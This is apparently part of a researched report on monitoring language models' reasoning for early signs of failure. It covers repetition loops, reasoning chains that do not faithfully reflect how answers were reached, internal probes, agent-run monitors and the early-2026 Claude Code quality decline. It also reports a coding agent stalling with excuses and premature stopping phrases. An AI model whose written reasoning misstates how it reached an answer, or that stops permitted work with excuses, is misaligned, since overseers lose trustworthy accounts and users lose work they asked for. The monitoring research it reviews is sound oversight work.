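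In early trials on the liar paradox, the judge version cut the average overlap from 0.37 to 0.18. In a larger trial of six tasks, each run three times, its average effect on repetition was close to zero, and it made the results worse on some tasks. The probe was trained on only 35 examples, which the judge version had labelled, and the agent's own model graded the quality of the work. The trial shows that such a monitor can run with little overhead, but gives little evidence that it recognises stalled reasoning.

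### Reversals

A program can count reversals by searching for phrases such as "wait" or "actually". This count is as easy to compute as a repetition score or measures from logs, such as those in the Claude Code case of early 2026. But it does not distinguish a successful repair from a loop.

A better method is to record the provisional answer after each step and count the reversals. The sequence 12, 15, 15, 15 contains one reversal, which may be a successful repair. The sequence 12, 15, 12, 15 contains three, which suggests that the model is returning to the same answers without making progress. Unless the provisional answers have a fixed form, a judge has to extract them, which takes one call per chain.

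Pipis and colleagues describe a reasoning chain that loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. Counting reversals could detect this even if the wording changed each time.

### Uncertainty along the chain

Log probabilities measure a model's confidence in each token it generates, and collecting them adds almost no cost if the API returns them. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) used them to predict wrong answers. They computed five quantities for every token, including the entropy of the probabilities and the gap between the two likeliest tokens, then took the average and maximum of each over the first 128 tokens, the first 256, and so on up to 2,048, and over the whole chain. For each of these lengths,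 a simple classifier used the ten resulting numbers to predict whether the final answer was wrong.

Across 23 combinations of model and test, reasoning failures followed two patterns. In committed failure, seen in 14 combinations, the model settles on a wrong path early, so the beginning of the chain predicts failure better than the whole chain does. In persistent uncertainty, seen in the other nine, the model never settles on a path, and the whole chain predicts failure best.

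The evidence for committed failure is weaker than the statistics suggest. Thoria and colleagues report that an early part of the chain predicted failure better than the whole chain in all 14 committed cases (p = 0.00006). But they classified a case as committed only if an early part had done better, so this result was guaranteed. They also used the best of up to six early parts, which gives the early parts an advantage by chance. Even so, the average gain was only 0.013 in PR-AUC, a measure of how well a classifier identifies failures (1 is perfect, and chance equals the failure rate).

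Agreement among 15 answers to the same question is a simpler measure, and it worked better. On graduate-level science questions, it reached a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with 0.42 for uncertainty within a single chain. Combining the two raised PR-AUC by 0.03 to 0.05, though for each of the three models the gain could have been due to chance. However, measuring agreement requires 15 times as many responses and, like semantic entropy, misses errors that the model repeats across answers.

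The classifier also needs examples of failures to train on, and a reliable model produces few. Thoria and colleagues had to exclude one model from the school maths test because it got only 1.1% of the questions wrong. A monitor could instead compare the average uncertainty on a fixed panel with its baseline. Like log probability tracking, this would reveal a change without showing whether the model had become worse.

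Some failures don't make a model less consistent. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models a graduate economics exam with and without a misleading passage. The passage cut the share of correct answers from 62% to 49%, but the explanations stayed coherent and the answers stayed consistent over five rounds. Uncertainty and repeated sampling would be weak signals of such a failure, and a judge that rewards fluent explanations could miss it.

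### Chain length and contradictory premises

If reasoning deteriorates, long problems might be expected to show it first. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested this on sixteen open-weight models with chains of rules such as "If A then B" and "If B then C". Given A, the model had to say whether the last item in the chain was "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". The chains had between 1 and 128 links, with 20 trials at each length.

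Most models had perfect or nearly perfect scores on chains of up to 64 links. At 128 links, the lowest scores were 70% and 85%, both from distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Irrelevant rules lowered scores somewhat more. With a chain of four links and 64 irrelevant rules, one of these models fell to 65%, though most of the others still scored well.

The models struggled most with contradictions. Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted an intermediate link and counted "Indeterminate" as the right answer. The seven models tuned to give direct answers scored near zero, and the nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

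But the right answer was "True" in every question about long chains and irrelevant rules. The early prime-number test had the same weakness. The direct-answer models scored about the same as they would have by always answering "True". They could also write at most 128 tokens, far too few to spell out 128 steps, so their perfect scores don't measure the quality of a written chain.

Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the contradiction test also has a problem. The prompt did not include an instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" is defensible. Chains with one missing link would be a better control because "Indeterminate" would be the only correct answer. Evaluators could then use a prompt panel with equal numbers of complete and incomplete chains to distinguish a growing tendency to answer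 "True" from a loss of reasoning ability.

### Length as a shortcut

The number of tokens in a chain is the easiest measure to collect, and it changes when reasoning changes, but both very short and very long chains can be a bad sign. GPT-4's replies about prime numbers shrank to almost nothing when its written reasoning disappeared. In Pipis and colleagues' tests, however, the weaker models wrote more. The small OpenThinker3 models wrote much longer responses than their more capable teacher, even at high temperatures, where loops had largely disappeared.

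The length of a reasoning chain also depends on style. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on chains that computed every quantity in a problem, including unnecessary ones, and its own chains contained about 2.5 unnecessary quantities on 15-operation problems. A model trained on minimal chains added practically none. A provider could therefore shorten a model's chains greatly by training it to be concise, without reducing its reasoning ability.

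A monitor should compare the lengths of reasoning chains prompt by prompt, alongside accuracy. If chains become 30% shorter and accuracy holds even on the hardest prompts, the model has probably become more efficient. If chains shorten and accuracy falls mainly on the hard prompts, the model may be stopping too soon. Longer chains may only reflect a more thorough style, but more verbatim repetition in them suggests that the model is looping.

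### Unfaithful chains

All these measures except answer accuracy and agreement depend on the written chain. Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, but Li and colleagues note that earlier experiments found that plausible chains can omit or misrepresent what influenced the answer.

Puduppully and colleagues show how loosely a model's chains and answers can be connected. They trained one model on chains taken from unrelated problems. It still answered 82% of problems of a familiar kind correctly, though every chain it wrote was for a different problem. A model trained to answer without a chain scored 88%, so the irrelevant chains didn't help. But unreadable text can be useful. Another model, trained on chains in which the first 30% of sentences were shuffled tokens, solved 75% of 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model without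 a chain. A step checker would have failed every chain from both chain-writing models, though only the model trained on shuffled tokens benefited from its chains.

Even an ordinary chain can contain steps that no longer affect the answer. The experiments in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut chains off at steps the model appeared to have made up after settling on its answer. This preserved or improved the answer more often than cutting the same chains at comparable steps elsewhere. An error in such a step is still a fault in the text, but correcting it would probably not change the answer.

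The simplest way to check whether a model's answer matches its reasoning chain is to hide the final answer from a judge, ask which answer the chain supports, and compare the two. This takes one judge call per chain. It catches a model that reasons its way to 24 and then answers 27, but not one that selects 24 first and then generates a justification. To catch the second kind, a tester has to alter the chain. *RFEval* (2026) inserts confident reasoning with a subtle flaw and tests whether the model's answer follows it. If the answer stays the same, the model may have detected the flaw or may not have been relying on the chain, so the tester also has to read what it writes next. Inserting text into a chain is easy with an open-weight model and often impossible through a commercial API.

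### Hidden chains

Many providers do not show the full chain. Li and colleagues distinguish the model's internal activity, the raw chain, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation written for the user. A summary can omit doubts, backtracking and self-corrections, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Reversal counts and repetition scores rely on these features, so a change to the program that writes the summaries could alter both measures even if the reasoning stayed the same.

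| Measure | Extra cost | With only a summary | With no chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step checking | $0.03–0.40 per solution in Wang and colleagues' test | Tests the summary | Possible if the answer includes written working |
| Repetition score | Practically none | Unreliable | Only for loops in the visible answer |
| Reversal count | Practically none for phrases, one judge call for provisional answers | Unreliable | Unavailable |
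| Uncertainty along the chain | Practically none where the API returns log probabilities | Usually unavailable | Usually unavailable |
| Match between chain and answer | One judge call | Tests the summary | Unavailable |
| Chain length | None | Only if the provider reports token counts | Only if the provider reports token counts |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Several responses per prompt | Unaffected | Unaffected |
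| Variants with changed numbers | One or more extra prompts | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Hidden chains are mainly a problem for outsiders. The provider can apply every measure in the table to the raw chains. It can also run probes on the model's internal activity, like those De Negri and colleagues used to raise alarms before some loops began.

Outsiders who can't see a model's hidden reasoning can still ask it to show its working. Yeadon and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for numbered steps and a final answer. Customers who rely on such working have good reason to check it for errors. But it is an explanation written for the reader, separate from the hidden reasoning, and either can get worse without the other.

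Changing the numbers in a question can expose some faulty reasoning without anyone reading the chain. In the pen example, a model that confuses packs with red pens gets the original question right but fails when the two numbers differ. A panel could include several versions of each problem, with numbers chosen so that common mistakes lead to different answers. The share of problems that the model solves in every version could then be used to detect such mistakes. This would require a few more prompts.

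## Whether the signals come before the failure or only with it

The measures described so far can show that a model's answers have become worse. An early warning has to come while the answers are still good. The main theoretical reason to hope for one comes from ecology and climate science, where some systems recover more slowly from disturbances before they collapse.

### Critical slowing down

A shallow lake can stay clear even when a lot of fertiliser washes into it, because underwater plants hold down the sediment and the clear water lets them grow. Above a certain level of nutrients, the plants can no longer keep the water clear, and the lake abruptly turns murky. Reducing the nutrients to just below that level does not restore the lake, because plants cannot settle in murky water. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011), a thesis that includes a 2009 review written with Marten Scheffer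 and others, explains that a system close to such a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down.

A one-line model shows what an observer would see:

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + eₜ

Here x is the system's distance from its normal state, e is a random disturbance with variance s², and a is the share of x that remains one step later. In the long run, the correlation between successive values of x (the autocorrelation) is a, and the variance of x is s² / (1 − a²). If a is 0.5, half of a disturbance disappears in one step, and the variance is 1.33s². If a is 0.9, that takes about seven steps, and the variance is 5.26s², roughly four times as large even though the disturbances are no larger. As a approaches 1, the system stops recovering and the variance grows without limit. Rising variance and autocorrelation can therefore warn of a tipping point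 even if nobody knows where it lies.

Dakos found rising autocorrelation before eight large climate shifts in the Earth's past. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added predators to a lake over three years and used a neighbouring lake as a control. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing, but after it had started to reorganise, so they did not give advance warning of the transition's onset.

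Other results are less encouraging. One later study is titled *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. Another, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, found no critical slowing down before market crashes, although variability did rise.

### Sudden and gradual faults

Slowing down requires pressure that builds gradually. If something pushes an ecosystem quickly into a degraded state, there will be no early warning, according to *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, note that in non-biological systems the strength of the signals depends partly on the speed of the transition.

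A faulty release is the extreme case, because no gradual decline precedes the failure. Measurements of the old GPT-4o's answers could not have revealed that the April 2025 update would flatter users. Measurements of Claude's earlier answers likewise could not have predicted the configuration error that put Thai characters into its English answers.

The theory also fits a prompt panel badly because a lake's state today depends on its state yesterday, while a model with fixed weights answers each new conversation from scratch. The model's score on Tuesday's panel does not depend on its score on Monday's, so a is zero in the one-line model however close the service is to a fault. Any autocorrelation in panel scores probably comes from something outside the model, such as daily traffic.

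Variance can still rise when a fault develops gradually, but the rise may not give early warning. Suppose the probability p of a right answer falls from 95% to 80% over several updates. The variance of a single right-or-wrong score is p(1 − p), so it rises from 0.0475 to 0.16. Meanwhile, the error rate quadruples from 5% to 20%, which an ordinary accuracy test would show just as soon.

Log probabilities are more likely to give an early warning. At a temperature near zero, a model keeps giving the right answer until a wrong one becomes more probable. If successive updates reduce the right answer's probability from 95% to 75% and then to 55%, the text stays the same but the log probabilities show the decline. This warning depends on the decline being spread over several updates, and a single release can cause all of it at once.

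Anthropic's misrouting fault of August 2025 was gradual in a different sense. The share of affected requests grew over several weeks, but the first misrouted request was already an instance of the fault. A sensitive enough monitor could have detected it up to three weeks before Anthropic opened its investigation, but not before the fault began.

Some gradual processes may end in a sudden change without slowing down first. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues that this happens when models train repeatedly on their own output and lose diversity. The proof covers a class of mathematical models and concerns repeated training, so it is weak evidence about a deployed model with fixed weights. An abrupt collapse can also have warning signs, as in the lakes that Dakos describes.

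The theory is more promising within a single response or conversation, where each new piece of text depends on what came before. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a repetition loop as a periodic orbit, a path that keeps returning to the same states. Dakos notes that some systems slow down before they begin to oscillate. Experiments could test whether language models do something similar before they loop.

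### Loops within a response

De Negri and colleagues' study of repetition loops is the most direct test of early warning. Their evaluation method, PREWARN, separates three tasks. Response classification means judging whether a finished response failed. Failure detection means judging, at each token, whether the failure has begun. Early warning means recognising that a failure is about to begin, in this study within the next 256 tokens, and it is the only one of the three tasks that leaves time to prevent the failure altogether.

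The dataset contains ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open-weight models (Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). On the main test prompts, between 3% and 9% of responses fell into a loop that lasted until the limit of 4,096 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 marked the onset of each loop, which is the first token of the first pass through it, before any text repeats. People then checked every marked response in the test sets and kept Claude's onset in 74% to 92% of cases, depending on the model.

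A monitor scores each token and raises an alarm when the score reaches a preset threshold. PREWARN sets this threshold so that at most 5% of the healthy responses in a separate set reach it. For each looping response in the test, it compares the position of the first alarm with the onset of looping.

The main monitors are frozen probes, each of which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations at one layer without changing the model. De Negri and colleagues trained them to fire starting 256 tokens before the onset. They compared the probes with random alarms and with simple, untrained rules that measure either repetition in the text or the model's confidence in its tokens.

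The table shows how often the first alarm came before the loop. The left half counts only looping responses in which a monitor raised an alarm, as De Negri and colleagues do. The right half multiplies these figures by the share of looping responses that triggered an alarm.

| Model | Probe, of flagged loops | Best repetition rule, of flagged loops | Random alarms, of flagged loops | Probe, of all loops | Best repetition rule, of all loops | Random alarms, of all loops |
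|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 66% | 30% | 25% | 66% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama | 59% | 36% | 34% | 59% | 36% | 10% |
| Mistral | 26% | 20% | 17% | 26% | 20% | 6% |

On Apertus and Llama, the probes raised an alarm before most loops began. The median first alarm came 172 tokens before onset on Apertus and 137 tokens before on Llama, but 108 tokens after onset on Mistral. The probes flagged nearly every loop in all three models, so on Mistral they are useful for detection but not for early warning.

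De Negri and colleagues conclude that no untrained rule warns much more often than random alarms. That is true in the left half of the table, which counts only the loops each rule catches. But random alarms miss about two-thirds of loops entirely, and as a share of all loops, the best repetition rules warn about three and a half times as often. These rules mostly pick out responses that have been repetitive from the start, so they may detect risky responses rather than the loop itself. The confidence rules do no better than random alarms among caught loops and about as well across all loops, which is discouraging for predicting loops from log probabilities.

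The probes' success may partly reflect response length. On Apertus and Llama, the loop usually begins after a healthy response would have ended, and the probes raise more alarms on longer healthy responses. De Negri and colleagues acknowledge this. It would be useful to compare the probes with a rule that raises an alarm once a response is longer than 95% of healthy ones, but their only length-based rule raises an alarm at the token limit.

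That rule shows why the AUC, a standard measure, can mislead. The rule's AUC is about 0.999 on all three models, as good as the probes', yet the rule never warns of a loop in advance. In another check, De Negri and colleagues rearranged the probes' scores within each Apertus response without changing the highest score. The AUC stayed the same because it depends only on each response's highest score, but the share of first alarms that came before the loop ranged from 1–2% to 95–96%, depending on the arrangement.

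De Negri and colleagues cite a hospital example of the same problem, an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn doctors of a dangerous reaction to infection. Its AUC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. On predictions made before doctors had ordered the first relevant test or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model seems to have learned partly from the doctors' suspicions.

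The share of flagged loops with an early warning also depends on the false-alarm budget. When the budget was cut from 5% to 1%, the share fell to 43% on Apertus, 18% on Llama and 8% on Mistral. With a 10% budget, it rose to 75%, 72% and 38%. In 1,000 Apertus responses, there would be about 32 loops. At the 5% setting, the probe would warn of 21 of them in time and raise about 54 false alarms. That many false alarms would be acceptable if the software only has to generate another response, but not if a person has to investigate each alarm.

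On programming contests and medical questions, two kinds of prompts that the probes had not seen in training, the share of flagged loops with an early warning fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. The Mistral figure was below the 20% for random alarms. However, the probes' false-alarm rate also fell, to about 0.3%, so the old threshold was much too strict for these prompts. The early-warning rates are close to those on familiar prompts with the 1% budget, which suggests that the threshold explains much of the drop. A provider could set a new threshold using only healthy responses to the new kind of prompt, but nobody has tested how many warnings this would recover.

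De Negri and colleagues also trained adapted probes, which add small trainable components to a copy of the model's layers and require a second pass through them. On the unfamiliar prompts, these probes gave alarms before almost all of the 24 Apertus loops. On Mistral, the results of the best version varied very widely between training runs. Many of the extra alarms came more than a thousand tokens before the loop. This suggests that, at least on Apertus, the probes predict that the response will go wrong at some point rather than that a loop is imminent.

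### Instability in conversations

Most failures in a conversation, unlike loops, have no clear starting point. Pendyala (2026) claims in the March preprint *Temporal Instability Phases Precede Reasoning Failure in Generative Models* that conversations pass through an unstable phase before they fail, and that this phase raises the near-term probability of failure by up to 58%. A later version, *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, replaces the original five-part score with a seven-part one and describes the method in detail.

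The new score starts with a simple text classifier that estimates the probability that an answer fails each of seven criteria: relevance, directness, structure, justification, consistency, acknowledgement of uncertainty, and completeness. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of failed criteria. Pendyala then computes three quantities from the last few turns: how far this sum has risen above its longer-term average, how long it has stayed high, and how much the worst single criterion has deteriorated. The instability score is a weighted combination of the three, and Pendyala divides it into low, middle and high states.

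The main data are 553 public conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each answer as acceptable or as one of nine kinds of failure, and human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a random sample. In the test set, a failure followed within three turns after 89% of high states and 38% of low ones, a risk ratio of 2.33. In other conversations from the same collection, the significant ratios were smaller, between 1.19 and 1.70.

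To test whether instability rises before a failure, Pendyala compared the five turns before each failure with the five turns before those. Across 312 pairs, the instability score was 0.0718 higher in the later window. A permutation test that shuffled the turns within each conversation 150 times gave p = 0.0067, about the smallest value that 150 shuffles can produce.

The rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is very small. The instability score is the first principal component of three standardised quantities, so its standard deviation in the training data is at least 1. The average rise is at most about 7% of a standard deviation, far too small to recognise in a single conversation.

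A more serious problem is that the "before" windows can already contain failures. Gemini labelled 46% of answers as failures. If failures were independent, only about 5% of five-turn windows would contain none. Failures probably cluster, because some users ask hard questions or keep returning to a task the model cannot do. The score could then rise because the conversation is already going badly. A test of early warning would use only the first failure after a series of good answers.

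Pendyala also reports that the states persist over several turns, as evidence that instability is a real phase. But the score is built from moving averages, so neighbouring turns share most of their data and even pure noise would persist. The statistical test assumes that successive states would be independent if there were no real phase, but the averaging makes them dependent.

The score also looks for much the same faults as the failure labels, including irrelevance, contradiction and incompleteness. Pendyala does not compare it with the obvious alternative, a rule that predicts another failure whenever the latest answer has failed. Without that comparison, the study shows that bad answers tend to come near other bad answers, but it gives no evidence of a phase that precedes the first one.

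### Warnings during agent runs

Agent runs are easier to study because many end with an automatic check of whether the task succeeded. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used about 62,000 recorded runs from four benchmarks: WebArena (using websites), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (tasks with added instructions) and TerminalBench (working in a command line).

Huang and colleagues' monitor uses only the record of the agent's actions and the responses it received. It sorts each step into one of 16 or 32 learned categories, and a small neural network updates the estimated risk of failure after every step. They trained the monitor to predict failure within a chosen number of further steps, or at any time before the end. They set the threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger the alarm.

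Averaged over these horizons, the monitor raised an alarm before the end in 56% of failed runs on WebArena and 93% on τ²-Bench, with the other two benchmarks in between. The false-alarm rate was sometimes higher than planned, reaching 13% on τ²-Bench. On average, the alarms came with 15% to 39% of the run left, depending on the benchmark. A simple anomaly detector flagged every failed run on three benchmarks but, as with loops, it did so late, with only 4% to 8% of the run left.

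The amount of warning depended strongly on how far ahead the monitor predicted. When it predicted failure within three steps on WebArena, its alarms came with an average of 3.5% of the run remaining, less than one step of an average nine-step run. When it predicted failure at any time, 40% remained. Some of that longer warning may come from recognising the task. Every task in the test set also appeared in the training set, and TerminalBench has hundreds of runs for each of its 89 tasks, so a monitor could learn that a certain task usually fails and raise the alarm almost at once. Huang and colleagues say they have not measured performance on unseen tasks or agents.

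All these lead times are measured back from the end of the run, not from the onset of the failure. Two of Huang and colleagues' examples show why this matters. In one, an agent had to restore a customer's picture messages. It repeated several repairs but never changed the phone's network mode from 2G, and the run ended in failure at step 20. The monitor raised its first alarm at step 13, when the agent could presumably still have changed the setting, so a warning would have been useful.

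In the other example, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of boots rather than return them if the agent could not do both. The agent processed a return first, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange. An alarm after that step might come long before the run ended, but too late for the exchange to go through. Both kinds of alarm would count as early under PrefixGuard's lead-time measure.

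### What signals from outside the model can do

*Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* describes model fish populations in which the warning appears only among the young, but fishery managers often count only the adults. Language models may pose a similar problem. In De Negri and colleagues' experiment, the best warnings of a loop came from internal activations, which a provider can read but a customer using a commercial API usually cannot. Repetition cannot appear in the text until the loop has completed its first pass.

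Meaning shifts and inconsistencies across formats are also limited because both are detected by comparing finished answers. If the new answer is wrong, the model has already failed on that prompt. The signal can still warn of failures on other prompts, or of worse ones later, if the fault spreads gradually. For example, a small rise in bad medical advice might precede a larger one. No published experiment appears to have measured how early such warnings come at a fixed false-alarm rate.

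Reasoning chains have a better chance of giving early warning because they come before the answer. A judge that finds a false step halfway through a chain can stop the model before it answers or acts. This warning comes within a single response, so it does not support Ruiz's claim that reasoning deteriorates across a service long before meanings shift. A fault introduced in one release would probably affect reasoning and meanings at the same time.

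An agent's record of actions can reveal trouble before the run ends, even without access to activations, but the monitor needs suitable training. When Huang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge the risk from the record without any training examples, it ranked risky moments no better than the simple anomaly detector and far worse than PrefixGuard. A next step would be to mark, in the same recorded runs, the first action after which the task could no longer succeed. Comparing the timing of the alarms with that action would show how many came early enough to change the result.

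## The decline of Claude Code in early 2026 as a test case

In early 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become careless and forgetful. On 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes it had made since the beginning of March. But in logs that one engineer, Ben Vanik, had going back to the end of January, the agent read fewer files per edit from mid-February. If this drop was connected to the later problems, it would be a rare real-world example of an early warning.

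### From February to the postmortem

Vanik and a colleague, Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD, used Claude Code for low-level programming such as graphics-chip drivers. At its best, it helped them merge 191,000 lines of code in a weekend. On 9 February, after a new model, Opus 4.6, was released, Claude Code began using adaptive thinking by default, which lets the model decide how long to reason. Earlier Opus models needed a fixed token budget for reasoning, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*.

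On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. The program sends this setting with each request, and it influences how much the model reasons before it answers or acts. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that high effort sometimes made the model think for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic misjudged which mattered more to users. It announced the change in the program and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium.

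Between 5 and 12 March, Anthropic also stopped showing the model's reasoning, which disappeared from users' log files as well.

The next harmful change, on 26 March, was a bug. A coding agent normally sends its earlier reasoning back to the model at every turn, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. The server caches the processed conversation to avoid processing it again for the next request, but deletes the cache after a period without use. If a user came back after more than an hour, the server had to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic meant to shorten the conversation by removing the old reasoning once, at that point. Instead, after one such break, the program removed all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the program removed even the current turn's reasoning.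 The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools.

This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which few tests would include. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

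Laurenzo posted the log analysis on GitHub on 2 April, according to VentureBeat. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on 6 April. He pointed to adaptive thinking and the lower effort setting but did not mention the bug, which was then eleven days old. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 12 April, the company BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its benchmark, and many people took this as proof of the decline. But the two scores weren't comparable, because the earlier test had 6 tasks and the later one had 30. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that on the six shared tasks, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. By then, Anthropic had also reversed the first two changes and had not yet made the third, so none of them was in effect.

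On 16 April, with the release of Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt because the new model was wordy. The limit was 25 words between tool calls (single actions such as opening or editing a file) and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to measure their effect, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

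All three changes were in the harness, whereas the infrastructure faults of 2025 were in the servers. Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so a monitor that sent test prompts to the API would have found nothing wrong. Even a monitor that ran Claude Code itself would have missed the bug unless it left a session idle for more than an hour.

The complaints were hard to interpret because each change affected different users at different times. Anthropic began to investigate in early March but could not at first tell the reports from the usual variation in feedback. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) mentions another theory, that users had grown used to a tool that once seemed magical and now noticed its flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. A software executive told LeadDev that about seven weeks passed between the first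 change and the postmortem.

### What the logs measured

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (Vanik, 2026) analysed 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, which contained 234,760 tool calls.

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | 24 Mar–1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits to unread files | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
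| Reversals per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

A file counts as unread if the agent has not opened it in its recent tool calls. Editing such a file is risky because the agent may break the surrounding code or duplicate something that already exists. Vanik counted phrases such as "oh wait" as reversals. An interruption means the user stopped the agent mid-task.

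The logs also allow an estimate of how much the model reasoned. Each block of reasoning has a signature, a string of characters that stays in the log when the text is hidden. According to McCanna's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, the signature contains the encrypted reasoning, while the readable text is only a summary. In 7,146 blocks that had both, the length of the signature correlated with the length of the text at 0.971. From this, Vanik estimates that the median block had about 2,200 characters until 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March, and 600 after 12 March.

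### Whether the fall was a warning

Reads per edit is the only measure available week by week. It fell from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 and 5.2 in the next two weeks, then to 2.8 in the week of 16 February. Vanik dates the first report of lower quality to 8 March. A monitor that calculated the ratio every Sunday would have produced the 2.8 figure on 22 February, 14 days before that report.

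However, the three earlier weeks were not enough to show that 2.8 was abnormal. Their mean is 11.1 and their standard deviation is 9.3, so 2.8 is within one standard deviation of the mean. The largest fall, from 21.8 to 6.3, came in the period that Vanik calls good. Projects may begin with a lot of reading and move on to editing. January's logs could have shown whether that was normal, but Claude had deleted most of them.

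It is also unclear when Vanik noticed the decline. Vanik's introduction dates its start to February, and interruptions had already doubled in the period before 8 March. Yet an appendix describes February's way of working as productive and says its success encouraged the user to run more agents. If Vanik was already correcting the agent more often in February, the ratio may have given no warning before Vanik noticed the decline.

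The case for a warning before onset is weaker still. The dates in the logs are a poor fit for the three causes in the postmortem, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that the symptoms align closely with them. The ratio had fallen to 2.8 before any of the changes, the logs cover only the first week of the bug, and they end two weeks before the length limit was introduced. The bug and the lower effort setting, which Anthropic introduced on 4 March, could explain why the symptoms got worse in March, but not why the ratio fell in February.

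Adaptive thinking fits the dates better. In the first reply, Cherny said that both adaptive thinking and the lower effort setting would have affected the reasoning length Vanik measured. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain the fall in February. If it also made the agent worse, onset was around 9 February. The ratio reached 2.8 the following week, so the signal would have come after onset, though possibly before the decline was noticed.

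### Other explanations for the trend

Vanik's use of Claude Code also changed greatly. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In early March, Vanik ran five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, and about a quarter of all requests came from subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for tasks such as research. If a subagent reads a file and the main agent then edits it, an analysis that treats their logs separately will count the edit as made without reading the file. Long sessions can cause similar miscounts, because the agent may have read the file too long ago for the read to count.

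By Vanik's account, this expansion came after the week of 16 February, so it does not explain the first fall in the ratio, but it could explain much of the rise in unread edits. The good period had only 72 unread edits, or 6.2% of the total, which implies about 1,160 edits overall. The next period had about 14,400 edits overall and ran until 7 March, the busiest day in the logs, so its 24.2% rate of unread edits may mostly reflect the first week of March.

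Edits from a few sessions on the same code are not independent, so a handful of tasks that needed unusually careful reading could have produced the low starting figure of 6.2%. If the edits were independent, chance alone would not explain the rise to 24.2%, since the 95% interval around 6.2% is roughly 5% to 8%.

The model may have changed as well. Vanik's baseline for reasoning length ends on 8 February, the day before the date Cherny gives for the new default, and the analysis does not separate results by model. Some of the early sessions may have used Opus 4.5, which behaved differently.

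Claude wrote the analysis from Vanik's data, and some of the numbers are inconsistent. It lists 5,608 user prompts for February but only 1,498 requests to the model, although a prompt normally needs at least one request. The February request logs are therefore probably incomplete too, which makes the reported 80-fold increase in requests from February to March unreliable.

The phrase detector has similar problems. Vanik wrote a script that looked for excuses and premature attempts to stop, such as "should I continue" or "good stopping point", and made the agent keep working. It reportedly found no cases before 8 March and 173 in the following 17 days. But the breakdown by type totals 149, and the daily counts, which cover only some of the projects, total 176.

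Vanik added each phrase to the detector's list after an incident in which the agent had used it, so the list will naturally match bad sessions better than earlier ones. It also contains phrases such as "existing bug", which an agent may use truthfully. Vanik suggests the detector as an early signal for all users. To test that, Anthropic would have to freeze the list and apply it to new sessions, including good ones.

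### Hidden reasoning and visible actions

Cherny replied that hiding the agent's reasoning changed only the display, and that an analysis of the logs might mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This objection matters for the figures after 5 March, but it does not explain the drop from 2,200 to 720 characters, which happened while the logs still contained the text of every block.

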